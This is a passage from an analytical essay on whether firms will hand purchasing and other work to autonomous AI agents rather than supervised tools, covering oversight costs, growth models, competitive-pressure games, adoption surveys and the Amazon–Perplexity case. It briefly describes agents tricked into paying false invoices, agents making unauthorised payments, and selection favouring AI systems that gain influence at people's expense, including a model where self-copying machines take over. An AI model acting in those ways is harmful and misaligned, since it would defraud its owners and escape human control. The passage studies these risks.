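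Sometimes the human makes things worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among moves the computer suggested, and by around 2007 teams increasingly won because an opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. At that point human review is harmful even if it takes no time or effort. Purchasing differs from chess because the manager may know things the agent doesn't, such as that a supplier is about to close.

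Gwern also suggests that pilots may no longer make flying safer, because human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. This is weak evidence, because accident records leave out the flights on which a pilot rescued a failing autopilot.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at the freelance marketplace Upwork, measured how much human feedback helps AI agents. The agents attempted 322 simple jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Expert freelancers wrote five to twenty criteria for each job, and an agent passed only if it met all the critical and important ones. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 completed 40%, 20% and 20% of the jobs on their own. After one round of expert feedback on failed attempts, the figures rose to 51%, 32% and 34%.

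Current models are much stronger, and these agents had no access to the web, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. Upwork also makes its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed. Human feedback raised the Claude agent's completion rate from 68% to 84% on web, mobile and software jobs, but only from 21% to 27% on administrative support. It helped more in the field where the agent was already good, perhaps because the agent could act on the advice.

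Yi and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing between working methods. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c and produces something worth V, its expected net value is s · V − c. The method with human feedback (H) beats the AI alone (A) when the job is worth more than

V* = (c_H − c_A) / (s_H − s_A)

For the Claude agent, feedback raised the success rate by 11.5 percentage points. If the feedback cost $20, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $174. The researchers expect AI alone to be best for cheap jobs, AI with feedback for more valuable ones, and humans alone for the most valuable. They expect the boundaries between these groups to move as prices and models change.

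This rule treats a failed job as worth nothing, which is right for a bad report that the client can throw away. But an agent that pays the wrong supplier leaves the company worse off than if the agent had done nothing. If each failure also causes a loss L, the same threshold applies to V + L instead of V. A $100 job that needs no feedback when failure does no damage therefore needs it when failure could cause $1,000 of damage.

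### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that a system learns more efficiently when it can choose what to look at, what to try and how long to think. This argument would apply even if human approval were instant and free.

Suppose a laboratory needs to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, but ten are enough if the laboratory uses each result to halve the remaining range. Gwern cites theoretical results in which choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

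Google DeepMind, for example, first trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, to predict the moves in human games. AlphaGo then played against itself, exploring positions that no human game had contained, and went from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to very poor moves, because good players hardly ever make them.

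This is good evidence that developers should let systems act during training, but much weaker evidence that anyone should let them act in the world afterwards. Many of the actions on Gwern's list happen entirely inside a computer. One is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input. Chatbots that only answer questions use it too. AlphaGo learned by playing, but a person can still use it as an adviser. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a member of the development team placed its stones on the board.

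Agents have one learning advantage that is harder to reproduce in a tool. A purchasing agent that makes forty different opening offers learns which suppliers make concessions. A tool has this information only if the manager makes the offers and records the results.

Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is a tool. Google tests different versions on its users, and enough drivers follow its directions to change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. The same doubt applies to YouTube's recommendations. Its engineers used reinforcement learning to account for how each recommendation affected what people watched later, and one of them called the result the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both systems fit the usual definition of a tool because a person still makes every turn and click, but people who follow advice without thinking provide little of the oversight that Karnofsky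 wanted.

### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it has all of a tool's options and more. Having more options can't make the best one worse. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough future for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses.

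The mathematics is correct, but "at least as good" allows for a tie, which gives nobody a reason to switch. The proof also compares the best possible systems as judged by a single goal. If that goal is wrong, an agent's extra options can make the outcome worse for the owner. For example, the furniture maker's agent could meet a goal of finding the lowest price by signing with a supplier that always delivers late. A tool with the same goal would have recommended the same supplier, but the manager would have said no.

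The ability to act also has drawbacks, even when the agent isn't using it. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account has to protect that access, because a criminal may trick the agent into paying a false invoice. A tool that can't make payments doesn't create this risk. Extra authority can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. A negotiator who has to ask her boss before making a concession can refuse more convincingly than one who could agree on the spot.

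Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, raised a different objection, arguing that most of the intelligence can sit in models that are not agents. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, and he didn't insist that every system keep a human in the loop. But he thought that training a very large model to make predictions from a fixed body of data was the most effective known way to turn computing power into intelligence. By his estimate, 99.9% of the computing behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, went into this training, and a light additional layer made it a useful chatbot. An agent could likewise be a thin layer on top of a model that only predicts.

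Developers now put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning, so Barak's figure no longer describes the leading models. His broader point still weakens Gwern's claim that tools must be less intelligent, and some proposals for non-agentic AI rely on a similar separation between intelligence and agency. But his point doesn't affect the argument about time. A company that drops a six-minute approval saves six minutes whether the intelligence is in the tool or the agent. If the agent is only a thin layer, adding it to a good tool should also take little work.

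### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

Small savings on individual tasks could add up to a large difference for a whole economy. Sytsma (2025) modelled two extreme cases from 2025 to 2045 in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as an average worker.

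Both worlds use a standard production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to what goes into it:

Tool World: Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A · (L + ω · N))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent is worth, which Sytsma varies between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35. If agents supplied as much labour as all the human workers, the labour term would double and output would rise by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%, even with no additional physical capital.

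The number of agents is N = χ · C, where C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents that each unit can run. Agents raise output, society invests part of that output in more hardware, and the hardware runs more agents. Hardware also gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 price. From a date between 2026 and 2030, χ rises as the price falls, to represent agents helping to create more agents.

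Agents speed up research as well. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent is itself a researcher, as productive as between 1 and 20 humans. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs ever more researchers to maintain the pace of discovery, and only Agent World can add them faster than its human population allows.

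Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster at the median. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce, but only by about 0.1 points a year.

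The average ratio of 3.6 is well above the typical result. An economy that grows 5.8% a year for twenty years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one that grows 2.0% a year. With the median growth rates, the ratio is 1.65. The reported average is higher because growth was explosive in a few simulations, and Agent World finished several orders of magnitude ahead. In a set of 1,000 runs, a single one that ends 1,000 times larger adds about 1 to the average ratio. The 1.65 ratio better reflects the middle of Sytsma's range, though a 65% larger economy would still be an enormous gain.

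Much of the gap also follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma says it is unsurprising that Agent World grows faster, since the model ties Tool World to the growth of the human population and frees Agent World from that limit. The model treats humans and agents as perfect substitutes, so the economy never runs short of anything only people can provide. If humans and agents instead need each other to be productive, the human workforce would limit Agent World's growth too. Sytsma cites studies of current AI that suggest that they do.

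Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control. Its agents do what people want, cause no disasters and need no costly supervision. Workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other activities. The model leaves out the errors that make a $10 review worthwhile, so it can't show whether agents are better once losses from their mistakes are counted.

Growth rose only slightly in simulations where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up 90% or more, Agent World's lead exceeded 25 percentage points a year by 2045. This doesn't show that a government would lose most of the benefit by limiting the agents' share, because the simulations with the most agents were largely those in which agents were cheap to run or investment in computing was high, and either would have raised growth anyway.

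Neither of Sytsma's two worlds includes agents that do most of the work under human supervision. Suppose every worker became a supervisor of ten agents, each as productive as one worker. The labour term would be ten times as large, and output would be about 4.5 times as large with the same capital and technology. Population would still limit growth, but at a far higher level of output than in Tool World. Most of the difference between the two worlds comes from letting AI do the work, and a good part of it could remain even if people had to supervise.

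Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's safety would have to be to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The answer was between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on attitudes to risk. Counting the years after 2045 raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. Sytsma calls the threshold up to 2045 relatively modest, given that the risks people fear from autonomous AI include human extinction. But the calculation assumes a single planner who chooses for the whole economy and has no rivals.

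## How competition turns an advantage into pressure to adopt

Sytsma's planner can weigh the benefits of agents against their risks without considering what anyone else decides. A company must also consider competitive pressure, the loss it expects if its rivals adopt a technology and it does not. This pressure differs from the ordinary appeal of a profitable technology, because a monopolist can turn down a saving and still stay in business.

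### A game between two firms

Suppose the furniture maker has one rival, and each must decide whether to let agents buy materials without a manager's approval. The table gives their annual profits in millions of dollars, with the furniture maker's first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker holds back | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Furniture maker deploys | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

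If the rival holds back, the furniture maker earns 14 by deploying and 10 by holding back. If the rival deploys, the furniture maker earns 7 by deploying and 4 by holding back. Deploying is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore deploy and earn 7, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mere promise to hold back doesn't help, since a firm that believes its rival's promise gains 4 by breaking its own.

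Profits fall from 10 to 7 because the firms pass their savings on to customers while still paying for the agents and their mistakes. Customers may well be better off, so a trap for the two firms is not necessarily bad for society.

A liability charge can change the outcome. If each deployer expects to pay c for harm its agents cause, it earns 14 − c when it deploys alone and 7 − c when both deploy. With a charge above 4, each firm does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so both earn 10 and neither pays the charge. At 3.5, a lone deployer earns 10.5, which still beats 10, but a second deployer would earn 3.5 instead of the 4 it gets by holding back, so only one firm deploys. Below 3, both deploy and earn less than they would with no charge.

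The game also changes if deploying alone pays 9 instead of 14, perhaps because the first firm to use agents has to discover all their faults at its own expense. Each firm then prefers to do what the other does, so it is stable for both to hold back or for both to deploy. Holding back is better for both, and they can reach that outcome without any penalty if each is confident enough that the other will hold back. If p is the chance that the rival deploys, holding back earns 10 − 6p on average and deploying earns 9 − 2p, so holding back is better only when p is below 25%. A manager who is 70% sure that her rival will hold back would still earn more on average by deploying.

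In this version, the belief that agents are inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Dotson (2015) points to research on the social processes that lead people to see a technology as obligatory or unavoidable. If enough managers see agents this way, they will deploy them even though they would all have preferred not to. In the original dilemma, the belief makes no difference because everyone deploys agents anyway.

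Both versions assume that the firms choose only once, but real competitors can respond to each other year after year. In the original dilemma, each firm could hold back until the other deploys, then deploy permanently. A firm that deploys first would then earn 4 more in the first year than under mutual restraint, and 3 less in every later year. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, restraint is at least as profitable when δ is at least 4/7, a discount rate of at most 75% a year. If the other firm takes three years to notice, δ must be at least 0.83, a discount rate of at most about 20%. Restraint is also harder to maintain among many firms, and an explicit agreement between competitors to avoid a technology could break competition law.

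### What decides the payoffs

The numbers in the table are invented, and the real loss from holding back varies widely between businesses. If purchasing work makes up 2% of the price of a cabinet and agents halve the cost of that work, rivals that use agents can charge 1% less. A furniture maker that loses 3% of its sales for each 1% difference in price can probably survive that. A broker whose fee mostly covers finding and comparing suppliers has a much bigger problem. If that work is 40% of its price, rivals with the same agents can undercut it by 20%.

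The payoff when both deploy is harder to estimate. It falls to 7 only if competition passes most of the savings to customers, and experiments with pricing agents suggest that it may not. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models, choosing how much each firm should produce, produced less than firms would in the standard competitive equilibrium. Prices sometimes reached 200% of the equilibrium level without explicit coordination. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), more realistic conditions brought prices most of the way down to the competitive level. Even with every competitive factor combined, prices stayed one-seventh of the way from that level to the one that would maximise the firms' joint profit.

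*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also cites evidence of collusion among German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. If agents kept prices high enough for both firms to earn 12, the dilemma would disappear. Both firms would gladly adopt agents, and their customers would pay the higher prices.

It would be hard to tell from firms' continued use of agents whether they are glad to have them. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) defines an "adoption equilibrium" as one in which no player would do noticeably better by going back to setting prices by hand, given what the others are doing. Two firms that each earn 7 with agents meet this condition if a firm that went back alone would earn 4. Two firms that each earn 12 with agents can meet it too.

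The payoffs can also change as agents spread. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Some agents may work best with copies of themselves, so each new user makes them more attractive. Others may do well by exploiting a common type of agent, then lose that advantage once its users switch to another.

### Selection without a race

Cautious firms can lose ground even if nobody thinks about rivals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Companies vary in how much authority they give to AI, they keep and copy practices that work, and the more successful ones grow. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour AI systems that gain influence at people's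 expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls such traits "selfish", even when nobody designed them with that aim. One example is helping to develop more intelligent successors that people find harder to understand.

Selection can be very slow. If one group of firms grows at a rate g₁ and the other at g₂, the ratio of their sizes after t years is

ratio = initial ratio × ((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))^t

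Suppose firms with autonomous agents start with 5% of a market and grow 5% a year, while cautious firms grow 3%. The firms with agents would take about 153 years to reach half the market, or about 17 years if they grew 23% a year instead. Imitation would speed this up, because managers who see a competitor succeed can copy it before their own firms fail.

The growth rates must also account for firms that fail. If surviving firms with autonomous agents grow 23% a year but more than 16% of firms with such agents collapse each year, the group as a whole shrinks relative to the cautious firms. Selection then favours caution, even though the survivors grow faster than the cautious firms.

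In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, since competitive pressure can exist even where nothing adapts. They expect agents that act autonomously and adapt to have an advantage over systems with humans in the loop, though they don't measure this advantage. They add that developers can change software much faster than evolution changes a species. But they include consumers and regulators among those who decide which AI models people use, copy or ban. An agent that wins customers by making unauthorised payments has an advantage only where customers and courts tolerate those payments.

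The agents' starting design also matters. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated game that tempted each player to exploit the others. New generations of agents could inherit the strategies of successful ones. Agents built on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time across the generations. Those built on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini often fell below 60%. These models are now old, but the same selection process led to different behaviour depending on the starting model.

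Hadfield and Koh report a much bleaker theoretical result by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than others. If buyers can't perfectly tell the mutants apart, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero. Because the result depends on buyers failing to identify some mutants, inspection and records of an agent's past behaviour could matter a great deal.

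### Keeping up with the average

Individual workers face a similar problem when employers compare them with one another. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who can hand part of their thinking to AI. This raises their output now but erodes the skills they need to check the AI's work or manage without it. Meng calls the resulting stock of work that they could not reproduce or verify "cognitive debt". Each person's payoff is

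u = y − χ · max(0, ȳ − y)

where y is her output, ȳ is the average output and χ is the penalty for each unit by which she falls short, such as lower pay or a worse ranking.

Suppose an extra hour of AI use raises a worker's output by $8 but costs her $10 in lost skills, and χ is 0.5. If she alone gives up that hour, she saves $10 but loses $8 of output and pays a $4 penalty, which leaves her $2 worse off. If everyone gives it up, average output falls too, so nobody pays the penalty and each person is $2 better off. AI use can therefore stay too high even though every worker would prefer that everyone used it less.

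Meng concludes that people adopt more AI than is good for society, and proposes a tax on its use. However, the equations for individual choices don't capture the trap in this example. When everyone produces the same amount, nobody falls below the average, and Meng solves for each person's choice as if the penalty for falling below it were zero. In those equations, people adopt too much AI because they ignore two other costs: a greater risk of widespread AI failures and a smaller supply of people able to catch errors. The model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these costs.

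Meng also considers how workers might respond to an AI failure. They could use AI less and rebuild their skills, but those who must meet a fixed output target may use it more, because their skills are now too weak to meet the target without it. Competition can thus make agents harder to give up after they have caused harm.

### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe applies the selection argument to whole societies. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that, according to historians who oppose determinism, technology merely opens. A society can ignore a useful technology for a while, but if another society gains power from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to its rival. He named this theory "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015.

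He thinks it explains why scholars disagree about determinism. Researchers who study a few people over a few years see accidents, arguments and choices, while those who compare civilisations over centuries see similar technologies spreading almost everywhere. Both can be right, because competition may leave plenty of room for choice in the short run and remove it in the long run. *Dilemmas of Determinism* likewise attributes part of the dispute between philosophers and historians to the scale at which they work.

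Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and foreign contact for over two hundred years. He exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology altogether, since its gunsmiths kept making matchlocks in small numbers. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan could not keep its restrictions forever, but they lasted as long as they did partly because the sea made invasion difficult.

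The theory doesn't require constant war, because leaders can foresee defeat and reform in time. This makes the theory harder to test, since a historian can attribute almost any reform to a threat that never materialised. Dafoe acknowledges this difficulty and says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. A country that kept human approval for furniture orders would be very unlikely to provoke an invasion, but it might see much more danger in requiring approval for agents that directed drones or defended its computer networks.

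Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of this idea with data on twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They expected countries to adopt technology faster when power was spread more evenly, because each country would then face more serious rivals. Their measure of concentration is

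concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of countries and πᵢ is country i's share of the world's power resources, such as population, military spending and steel production. It is zero if all countries are equal and one if a single country has everything.

They compared concentration with the annual growth in each technology's use per person across 82,567 observations, allowing for war, civil war, type of government and use of the technology in nearby countries. At average concentration, use grew 4.26% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 16 years. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use grew 5.6% a year, which doubles it in about 12 years.

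The large number of observations makes this result look more certain than it is. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the data contain only about 188 scores, one for each year. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis on 188 yearly averages and again found a strong relationship, with concentration alone accounting for about 40% of the variation. Changes in concentration also helped predict later adoption, but adoption did not help predict later concentration. This indicates that concentration changed first, though something else may have caused both changes.

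Even if competition caused the whole difference, it changed the speed of adoption by about a third. The data cover only technologies that many countries came to use widely, so they can't show whether competition also forces countries to accept technologies they might otherwise have refused permanently.

In Milner and Solstad's account of Sweden's railways, a large economic advantage was not enough for a generation, until foreign competition changed a political decision. Railways could cut freight rates by more than half, yet parliament rejected state funding for over 25 years and private schemes failed. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853 and made politicians worry about Sweden's security. Supporters compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon agreed to build the main lines. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

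### "If we do not, others will"

Developers often defend building a risky technology by saying that somebody else would build it anyway. One can assess this argument by estimating how many months a developer's decision moves the technology's arrival and how it changes the form the technology takes.

Suppose n equally capable teams are working independently to build a new kind of agent. If each team's chance of success stays constant over time and each would take ten years on average, the average wait for the first success is 10/n years.

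| Number of teams | Average wait | Average wait if one team quits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 months | 120 months | 60 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 6.3 months | 0.3 months |

If one of twenty teams quits, the agent is delayed by about ten days, but if one of two quits, the delay is five years. The delay is shorter if the team's staff and investors move to its rivals. With five teams, it falls from 6 months to about 2.7 months if the rivals gain half of the lost capacity.

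The same argument can mislead a group, since each team can be replaceable without the outcome being inevitable. Each of the five teams may reason that quitting would delay the agent by only six months. But if four quit, the average wait rises from 24 months to 120, and if all five quit, the agent doesn't arrive until someone else starts work on it.

Dafoe describes society as a system that may push back against a person's efforts with weaker, equal or stronger force. Rivals replace a developer completely only when the force is equal. He also argues that breakthroughs have a limited window. Some ideas behind neural networks had to wait until computing was cheap enough, and then many people could try them. If he is right, a single developer can't make a breakthrough happen much earlier or later once the necessary computing power is widely available.

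For a product already on sale, replacement depends on how buyers and rival sellers respond to price. If one seller withdraws, the price tends to rise, which encourages other sellers to expand and some buyers to go without. For a small withdrawal, the fraction that rivals don't replace is

E_d / (E_d + E_s)

where E_d is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%, and E_s is the percentage rise in supply. If E_d is 1 and E_s is 3, withdrawing 1,000 agents leaves 250 fewer in use. Software companies can supply extra copies very cheaply, so E_s for similar agents is probably much higher and replacement nearly complete. It will be less complete if the seller controls something that rivals lack, such as a payment network or a patent.

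Rivals may also choose not to deploy agents. In the game where deploying alone has a payoff of 9, one firm's credible restraint gives the other a reason to hold back too. The claim "If we do not, others will" may therefore be false in this game, although it is true in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even if competitors would fully replace a developer that stayed out, that developer can change the form of the technology by taking part. If it wins 30% of the market with agents that ask for approval before large payments, and its customers would otherwise have bought agents that don't ask, it has made those customers' agents safer. But if it was the fifth team to join the race, it also brought the technology forward by six months. A developer that says it is better for a careful company to build agents should count both effects.

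### What weakens the pressure

A firm with few serious rivals can hold back more easily. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that industries dominated by a few firms tend to adopt new technology more slowly. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may create such industries. What one agent learns can improve every copy in the company, so its costs may keep falling as it grows, until only a few very large firms remain. Those firms would face less pressure to use agents in any particular way, though by then they would already depend on agents.

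A rule that applies to all rivals removes the advantage of skipping human approval. In the earlier example, rivals can undercut a furniture maker that alone pays $6 per order for a manager's approval. They lose that advantage if every furniture maker must have a person approve orders above $5,000. The rule works less well if foreign factories can avoid it and sell in the same shops, so it may need to cover everyone who sells in the market, wherever they are.

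A rule does not always have to cover every firm. In the simulations in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, making only the few largest firms respond competitively was enough to bring prices back to the competitive level. But that result concerns price collusion, and a rule about approvals might need wider coverage because small firms could win customers by avoiding it.

Liability is harder to apply in practice than in the two-firm game. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or control, and users increasingly give agents very general instructions. If courts excuse half the harm, a charge meant to be 5 becomes 2.5, and both firms deploy again. Hadfield and Koh discuss two possible remedies, registering each agent to a legally responsible person or company and licensing agents for sensitive work.

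Some customers will pay for human service. If agents let a rival charge $50 less for designing a kitchen, the furniture maker can keep the customers who will pay over $50 more for a human designer. This may support a smaller business, provided those customers bring in enough to cover its fixed costs and can tell whether a person did the work. Their preference does much less to relieve the pressure to use agents for purchasing, because few people who buy a cabinet care who ordered its hinges.

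The case for resisting the pressure together is strongest where agents only move money or customers from one company to another. If the furniture maker's agent bargains $100 off the price of a delivery, the supplier loses $100. Once the supplier gets an equally good agent, the price may return to where it started, but both companies will be paying for software. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which people choose ever tougher agents to bargain for them and more deals collapse. Neither company can safely give up its agent alone, but a country that limited this use for everyone would lose little or no output.

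## How far agents have been adopted, and where they have been limited

If companies that refuse agents lose business to companies that use them, agents should have spread beyond enthusiasts by now, and the holdouts should be struggling. Survey figures from 2026 show agents spreading quickly among large companies and hardly at all among smaller ones. It is harder to tell whether the holdouts are struggling, because few published figures compare them with companies that use agents.

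### AI use of any kind

The most widely quoted figures count any use of AI, so a business where a clerk edits emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agents sign contracts. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs used a Census Bureau survey to estimate in December 2026 that 25% of US business establishments use AI, up 0.4 percentage points. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The Bureau widened its survey question in November 2025, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

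The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of employers. The earlier rows in this table come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| US employees who use AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
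| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use of AI doubled in just over a year, but 47% of employees still use it less than a few times a year, or never.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, reports a much higher figure than the Census Bureau's. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. More than a third of those who said this work for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, whereas most American businesses are small. Only 37% attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025.

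### Companies that use agents

The McKinsey survey defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. In 2026, 40% of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion had gone beyond pilots and were "scaling" agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

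An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one department. In any given business function, no more than 12% of the survey's respondents were scaling agents. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

Among large companies, most of the growth came from those already trying agents out. The share still experimenting fell from 25% to 16%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. Among smaller organisations, the share without agents fell from 42% to 41%. If fear of falling behind were forcing reluctant companies to adopt agents, the share without them would probably have fallen faster.

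Set-up costs, rather than deliberate restraint, could explain the gap in adoption between large and small companies. Suppose it costs $200,000 to connect a purchasing agent to a company's accounts and put controls around it. If the agent saves 54 minutes of staff time on each order, at $60 an hour, and uses 50 cents of computing, the company recovers the cost after about 3,700 orders. A manufacturer that places 50,000 orders a year would take four weeks. A furniture maker that places 500 would take more than seven years, so it loses nothing by ignoring agents for now. If the set-up cost fell to $10,000, the furniture maker would recover it in under five months, and the smaller companies in McKinsey's figures might then adopt agents quickly.

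About one in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, and about one in ten said it had limited its use of agents for the same reason. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, says the price per token (the unit of text developers charge for) has fallen, but companies' use of tokens has grown even faster.

Agents can also put pressure on software companies by reducing their sales, whether or not those companies use agents themselves. Almost a third of respondents (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because its own staff could build it with coding agents.

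None of these figures measures the use of active participants. McKinsey's definition covers both an agent that prepares an order and waits for a manager's approval and one that pays the supplier without asking. The share of large companies with active participants at scale is therefore probably well below 40%, but the survey did not measure it. The survey does contain a hint that supervision and profit can go together. Respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit, and called its value significant, were more likely than others to have worked out when a person must check a model's output.

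There is little sign yet of the wholesale replacement of workers that Barnett and colleagues predict. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nonetheless risen to 39%. Goldman Sachs found a modest effect across the US economy, estimating that AI lowers monthly job growth by about 25,000 by replacing workers and raises it by about 9,000 by assisting them (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*, 2026). Those estimates cover all kinds of AI, not only agents.

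### Whether adopters pull ahead

The share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share profiting from it stayed at 37%. This could mean that agents are not worth much, or that they are valuable but competition passes the savings to customers, so it does not rule out competitive pressure. In the two-firm game, each firm's profit falls from 10 to 7 when both deploy agents. Neither would tell a survey that agents had raised its profit, but if only one firm then dropped them, its profit would fall further, to 4.

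Telling these apart requires comparing adopters with non-adopters. Tinkoff and colleagues come closest, comparing 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents. High performers were 2.7 times as likely to be scaling agentic AI. But the survey defines a high performer as someone who credits AI with a large share of profit, so we would expect them to use more of it. Nearly three-quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, and they spent more on AI and had more committed leaders. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much agents contributed to their profits.

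Studies of employment have similar limits. According to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff. Growing companies can better afford new technology, so the growth may have come first, and the finding includes no matching figure for employers without AI. Goldman Sachs found that employment grew more slowly in industries where companies use AI more. Both findings can be true, because a company can grow by taking customers from others in a shrinking industry. Neither finding distinguishes agents from chatbots or shows which companies survive.

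Even a careful comparison of adopters and holdouts within one market could mislead. If one firm in the game deploys alone, it earns 10 more than the holdout (14 against 4), but the holdout would gain only 3 by following, since the rival would then lose its advantage. To measure the pressure, a researcher would compare holdouts whose rivals use agents with similar holdouts whose rivals don't. In the game, a holdout earns 4 if its rival deploys and 10 if neither firm does, so the pressure is 6. The researcher would also need figures from before anyone adopted, in case the markets already differed. Better still, a developer with a waiting list could choose at random which towns' businesses get its agent first.

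### Amazon's attempt to keep out a shopping agent

A platform can limit agents by refusing to deal with them, as Amazon has tried to do with Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which logs into a user's account and places orders. Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). If so, the private agreement held only until one company saw an advantage in breaking it.

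Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping agent in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. An appeals court overturned the ban in August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the court reasoned that the law against computer hacking prohibits people from entering a computer without permission, and that the person entering Amazon's site was the user, who had an account there, not Perplexity. The judges added that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

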